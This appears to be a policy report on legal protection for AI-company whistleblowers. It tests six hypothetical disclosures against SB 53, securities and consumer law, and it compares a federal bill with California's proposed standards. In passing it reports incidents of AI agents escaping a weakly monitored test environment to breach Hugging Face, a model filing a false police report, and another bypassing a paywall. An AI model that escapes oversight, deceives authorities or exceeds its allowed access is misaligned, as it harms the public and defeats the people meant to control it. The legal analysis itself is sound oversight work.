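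The nonprofits' suit offers some support for his first point. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. If every leading developer has this problem, OpenAI can argue more plausibly that its safeguards were reasonable by industry standards. That would help it against the unfairness and nuisance claims, but not much against the deception claim, because a company that promises constant oversight has to tell the truth about it whatever its competitors do.

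The improvements since July are a good reason for a judge to order less, but they cannot make an earlier statement true.

### What an employee could have reported in June 2026

Suppose OpenAI fired an engineer in San Francisco after she told her manager in June 2026 that the test environment was too weak to hold the newest models and that nobody was watching the tests closely enough. She would have been right about the danger, but section 1102.5 would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe she was disclosing a violation of law.

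The incident-reporting duty would not have helped her, because no critical safety incident had happened. The table lists what else she could have reported.

| What she could have reported | Law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was misleading the public about how it controlled its tests | Unfair Competition Law; section 5 of the FTC Act | She needed a particular public statement and evidence against it |
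| The same statement misdescribed how OpenAI managed catastrophic risk | SB 53's ban on false statements | She had to connect weak test controls to a catastrophe |
| OpenAI had left out a control that its framework promised | SB 53's framework duty | The most relevant promise was in the Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 may no longer have covered |
| The tests were an unfair practice or a public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law; Civil Code | She was predicting harm, and the theory was untested |
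| OpenAI had misled its investors about test security | Rule 10b-5 | Dodd-Frank protected her only if she had already written to the SEC |

A report about misleading public statements would have been her best choice. If she had read that OpenAI tested its models under constant oversight, and had seen long gaps in the monitoring records, she would have had good grounds to think the company was deceiving people, without needing to predict an escape. Bonta's later suit would help her argue that her view of the law was reasonable, although a court would have to judge her belief by what she knew in June. She could have been protected even if Bonta eventually lost. Her warning would also have made it harder for OpenAI to use SB 53's good-faith exception if it later repeated the claim about oversight.

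Her position would have been stronger if she had found signs that agents were already escaping. Bonta alleges that such signs existed in the weeks before the attack, which might include the end of June. Laws against hacking generally apply to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so an escape that nobody at OpenAI knew about would probably not have been a crime by the company. If managers had read her evidence and let the agents continue, she could have argued more plausibly that they were knowingly allowing unauthorized access.

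If she was a covered employee, she could also have reported a specific and substantial danger under section 1107.1 without identifying any violation. She would have needed reasonable grounds to expect a catastrophe, but she would not have had to predict the July breach, which fell far short of one. She could have argued, as Bonta now does, that a model able to break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital network or a power grid. A court might accept this if the test results showed that the models could defeat well-protected systems, but not if she had only a general worry about escaped agents.

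Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." If the engineer had written only that warning to her manager, she would have described a grave danger without naming a violation or giving the evidence that section 1107.1 probably requires.

A colleague in New York could have reported the weak controls as a danger to public safety under section 740, even if they did not expect more than 50 deaths. A colleague in Dublin could not yet have relied on the EU's Whistleblower Directive to report a breach of the AI Act, because the Directive did not cover such breaches until August 2.

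The engineer's position would have been much weaker if OpenAI had never described its testing in public. She would have had no misleading statement to report, and if the framework did not cover test security, she could not have reported a breach of it either. Unless she was a covered employee who expected a catastrophe, she would have had to argue that the unsafe testing was itself unfair or a public nuisance, a question the court in San Francisco has yet to decide.

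## Which warnings about AI risks become reportable

The engineer who warned OpenAI about its test environment could see a danger, but she needed to connect it to something the company had said or promised. Six hypothetical disclosures show when an employee can make that connection. In each, an employee working in California in December 2026 tells a manager and the state attorney general, but not the press. Every developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, and all but the one in case E are listed companies.

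The table checks each disclosure against the four groups of laws and shows which of the six conditions for protection fails: a promise that covers the case, a law that applies to the promise, a failure to keep it, a reasonable belief, a proper recipient, or a remedy strong enough to deter retaliation. The remedies are fairly weak in every case, so the table marks the last condition as failing only where the person has no clear remedy.

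| Disclosure | State AI law | Securities law | Consumer law | Promises to governments | Condition that fails | Protection in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The company skipped a test its framework promised | Breach of the framework duty | Only if it told investors the test took place | Only if it advertises the test | Only if a contract required the test | None | Almost certain |
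| B. It ran the test, but the system card misreports the result | False statement, unless the good-faith exception applies | Fraud if the company meant to deceive and investors would care | Deceptive if customers would care, even if it was a mistake | Possible crime if it knowingly gave officials the false result | None | Very likely |
| C. It followed its framework exactly, but the employee thinks the model is dangerous | No breach | None if it was open about the risk | Unfairness, an untested theory | Possible protection at a federal contractor | A shortfall | Unlikely for most employees |
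| D. It weakened its framework just before release and published a justification | No breach if the justification is true | Only if it misled investors about the change | Only if it still advertises the old promise | Only if a contract names the old version | A promise | Very unlikely |
| E. A private developer falsely told investors it had tested its safeguards | Possible false statement | Probable fraud | Usually none | Usually none | None | Likely |
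| F. A freelance contractor saw what happened in A | Same breach as A | Same as A | Same as A | Protection if the test affected federal payments | A remedy | Unlikely |

### Broken promises and false reports

The employee in case A needs only the text of the framework and records showing that the test was not done, whatever her job at the company. The main uncertainty is the wording of the promise. If the framework calls for the test only "where appropriate", her case becomes more like case C.

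In case B, suppose the model completed 13 of 20 steps in a test on making a pathogen, but the system card gives the figure as 3. This may be a typing error, which SB 53 might excuse, and the employee can't know whether it was deliberate. But she can also report the figure as a deceptive claim to customers, and consumer law has no exception for such mistakes. Leaving the result out would not necessarily help the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the results when it releases a new model, and the Institute for Law & AI counts a report that omits required information as a violation that any employee can report.

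Her case is much weaker if the card gives the right number and adds that the result "does not indicate a meaningful risk". Because that statement is a judgment, she would have to show that the company did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it.

In case E, the fraud rules apply even though the company is private, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for complaints to a manager generally does not. This gap in federal law matters less in California, where section 1102.5 protects any employee who tells her manager about a breach of a federal rule. A colleague in Austin who told only her manager would probably have no protection, because she had not written to the SEC. It remains unclear what the company meant by "tested". If it tested an earlier version of the safeguards, the employee in case E has to argue that its statement was a half-truth.

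### Dangers that nobody lied about

Suppose the employee in case C is a product engineer who finds that a new model can guide an amateur through shutting down a regional power grid. The company has run every test in its framework, published the results accurately and decided that the risk is acceptable. It has kept its commitments, so she has no breach to report.

If she were a covered employee, SB 53 would let her report a catastrophic danger without identifying a violation. But it probably would not help with this danger because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however many people they harm. She would be in a stronger position if the model could give expert help with a biological weapon, because the definition covers that help even when a human asks for it.

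The definition's threshold applies to the size of the harm, not its probability. A covered employee could report a 2% chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people, if a court agreed that 2% was a material risk. She could not use the same provision to report a 90% chance of 40 deaths with no other harm.

Other laws might help the product engineer. If her company sells to federal agencies, she could rely on the untested reading of 41 U.S.C. 4712, which protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". A colleague in New York could use section 740, which has no threshold of 50 deaths. A colleague in Dublin could report that the company had not adequately assessed or reduced a systemic risk, because the EU's AI Act requires it to do both, whatever its own framework promises.

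In case D, the promise no longer exists when the company releases the model. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework, and an employee who has read the new version can hardly claim to believe that the old one still applies. She may, however, be able to report the company's justification for the change. Suppose the company says its internal tests are as reliable as the outside tests it dropped, but she has a memo recording that outside testers found nine dangerous failures in the last model and the internal team found four. She can report that the company is misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company instead says, truthfully, that it dropped the tests because its competitors were releasing models faster, she has nothing to report, even though this explanation is arguably more alarming.

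Cases A and D could involve the same model, the same missing test and the same danger to the public, but the employee has protection only in A. Employees at a developer that makes demanding promises and sometimes breaks them therefore have more to report than employees at one that promises little and openly takes the same risks.

### The contractor

The contractor in case F has the same evidence as the employee in case A and can send it to the attorney general, who can act on it. But California's whistleblower laws do not stop the developer from ending her contract. According to the Institute for Law & AI, organizations that evaluate models for a developer have no protection either, even if they are taking part in a government investigation.

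The contractor's best hope of protection may be to show that she is legally an employee. The institute thinks a court might accept this if she had worked full-time for one company over a long period. If the missing test made the company's invoices to a federal agency false, the False Claims Act would protect her even as a contractor.

California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI favored extending whistleblower protection beyond reports of legal violations but noted trade-offs in covering contractors, according to Open Legal Blog Archive. One trade-off is that a company usually needs to be free to end a freelance contract when the work runs out. A company can easily use that freedom to disguise a reprisal, but it also has a hard time disproving a groundless accusation of one.

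### Whether serious dangers leave a false statement behind

Defenders of the present laws could argue that case C will be rare because a company with a seriously dangerous model will usually have told somebody that it was safe. Developers have to publish risk summaries and need to reassure customers and investors, so a company that knows about a grave danger must either admit it to all these people or mislead some of them.

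Past cases offer some support. Boeing knew about a problem with its flight control system when it praised the safety of its plane. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face apparently did not count as a reportable incident under most parts of SB 53's definition, but the California Attorney General could still compare OpenAI's public assurances about its testing with what happened.

But these examples are a biased sample. A fraud case requires a false statement, so a list of fraud cases will always make it look as if dangerous companies make false statements. A company that takes a serious risk openly is less likely to appear on the list.

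An attorney general also has advantages that an employee lacks. Rob Bonta's office had the power to demand documents, and it compared OpenAI's statements with its conduct only after the attack, which Bonta now calls "entirely foreseeable". An employee who foresaw the attack in June would have had to find the misleading statement herself and risk her job. Even with these advantages, Bonta did not rely on false statements alone. He also accused OpenAI of unfair practices and a public nuisance, neither of which requires a false statement.

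Companies can also become more candid. According to Boone, OpenAI published research in November 2026 finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cited the research as evidence against the company. An employee who now gives the same warning may still be raising an urgent problem, but she is no longer contradicting her employer, which has published the same finding.

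The argument also assumes that the company knows about the danger. If managers sincerely disagree with the one evaluator who has noticed it, their reassurances are honest and possibly reasonable opinions. So the argument is right only about dangers that a company recognizes and conceals. Even if the company has made a false statement, it can satisfy the law by correcting the statement, and still release the model.

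### Protecting reports of danger directly

A law can instead protect people who warn about AI risks, whether or not the company broke a promise. SB 53 does this only for covered employees and only for catastrophic risks. Luskin objects to the law's exclusion of lawful federal activity, and points out that the nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go much further. It would cover employees and independent contractors, including former ones, at almost any company that pays them for work. They could report to Congress, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a supervisor or someone at the company whom they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. They could report any of the following:

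- A violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
- A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.
- A failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The person would only need to reasonably believe that one of these had occurred. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back, along with twice her back pay and compensatory damages. She would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The company could not enforce an agreement to arbitrate against her.

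The bill protects reports of a company's failure to respond to a danger. This is slightly narrower than protecting reports of the danger itself, which is how supporters usually describe the bill. The engineer who discovers the power-grid problem on Monday and writes to a senator on Tuesday may not be reporting a failure yet, because the company has not had time to respond. She would be safer if she told her manager first and kept a copy of his answer. The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law, so a breach of SB 53 would qualify only if it also broke a federal law or left a serious danger without a proper response.

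PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* tracker still listed the bill in a Senate committee in July 2026, more than a year after Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the senators will have to reintroduce it. Rep. Obernolte's discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a separate section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

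The main argument for the bill is that many serious AI risks are still legal. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example. Under the bill, an employee who had foreseen it could have reported the danger without finding a law that OpenAI had broken. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, also wants Congress to pass the bill but would prefer a stronger version. It notes that the bill would protect only current and former employees and contractors.

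#### False alarms

AI researchers disagree strongly about how dangerous their models are. If a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade and her manager puts the chance near zero, almost any release could look to her like a failure to respond to danger. If the law protects employees who report such failures, the company might find it hard to discipline one who is just very difficult to work with.

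Courts have already applied the same wording about danger in the law that protects federal civil servants. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told a newspaper that reduced patrols had led to more accidents on a parkway near Washington. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the law protected this disclosure. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened, while an AI evaluator may have a much more serious harm to report but much weaker evidence about when it will occur. A general fear of extinction would probably fail the test, but a record of a model giving working instructions for a dangerous virus might pass.

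The cost of investigating false alarms also looks tolerable. Suppose officials spend $50,000 checking each report, and only one in 200 reveals a preventable danger. They would spend $10 million for each useful report, or 1% of the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The time of the few officials who can judge such reports is probably scarcer than money.

#### Secrecy

A useful report on a dangerous model may have to include confidential test results. The bill protects a "lawful act", but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. A developer could argue that an employee who sent confidential results to Congress to warn about a danger that broke no law was not acting lawfully, so the bill did not protect her. Congress could fix this with one sentence extending the immunity to reports of danger.

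Secrecy may also keep the public from learning about a danger. A report of a violation can lead to a lawsuit that anyone can read, but if the danger breaks no law, the report may stay in an official's files. This is especially true in California, where covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. The exemption makes sense because a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon could itself be dangerous.

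#### What an agency can do with the report

The most serious objection to protecting reports of danger is that the officials who receive them may have no power to act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change this, because it deals only with retaliation.

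A report could still help by leading the attorney general to look for a violation the employee missed, or by prompting a member of Congress to ask questions in public. But an employee who risks her career to stop a release may feel cheated if the agency thanks her for the report and the company releases the model on schedule anyway.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that three recent federal proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider SAFE, still a discussion draft, the strongest. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months.

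### Standards set by the state

California is considering a different solution, in which the state rather than the company decides what is safe enough. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that its Government Operations Agency developed with four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Independent organizations would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

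Several of the detailed proposals address problems that have come up under SB 53. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to show they can shut down their models. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, which would help the contractor in case F.

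These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to start work on legislation in January and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

The case for state standards is that an employee's protection would no longer depend on how much her company chose to promise. If the state required an outside bioweapons test before every flagship release, a company could not escape the duty by rewriting its framework a week before the release. Any employee could report a skipped test as a violation, without having to estimate how many deaths could result. The state would also have a rule to enforce. False alarms should be less of a problem too, because it is easier to check whether a test took place than whether a model is dangerous.

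But good standards will be hard to write. Anthropic found that its quick biology tests could not show whether the risk from its models was low or high, and a state agency may not do better. A vague standard would create the same disputes as a vague framework, while a precise one could soon be out of date, or could cover bioweapons but not threats to the power grid.

Standards could also weaken the position of someone who sees a danger the standards do not cover. If the engineer's company has met every state requirement and passed an independent check, it can say that experts have already considered her objection. Even if they have not, the claim might persuade a judge deciding whether her fear was reasonable.

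Auditors may also lack independence. According to Lost Coast Outpost, Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the work continues. The panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the recommendations but noted that they leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors.

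False alarms can do more harm when officials have the power to shut down a model, because hospitals and businesses could lose a system they depend on if an official acts on a mistaken report. But if officials must be nearly certain before acting, the power may be useless in an emergency. California could reduce this problem by letting officials first order a short delay or a new test. A pause before release would usually do much less harm than shutting down a system already in wide use.

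### The six disclosures under each alternative

The table shows how each proposal would apply to the six cases if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act became law as written and California adopted the November recommendations without lowering SB 53's threshold for reports of danger.

| Disclosure | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A. Promised test skipped | Protected if the company failed to respond properly to a serious danger or broke a federal law | Protected, as now |
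| B. Result misreported | Protected if the false claim breaks federal consumer or securities law | Protected, as now, and a verifier may confirm it |
| C. Framework followed, model dangerous | Protected if the company failed to respond properly to the danger | Protected if the model breaches a state standard |
| D. Framework weakened | Same as C | Protected if the company no longer meets a state standard |
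| E. Investors misled | Protected, even for a complaint to a manager in another state | Little change |
| F. Contractor saw the skipped test | Protected on the same terms as the employee in A | Protected |

The federal whistleblower bill would do more to protect someone who notices a danger nobody planned for, while state standards would do more to make the company fix it. With only California's standards in place, the engineer worried about the power grid would be protected if a standard covered that kind of misuse. If Congress passed only the bill, she could report the danger whatever the standards covered, but the agency she told might still have no power to delay the release.
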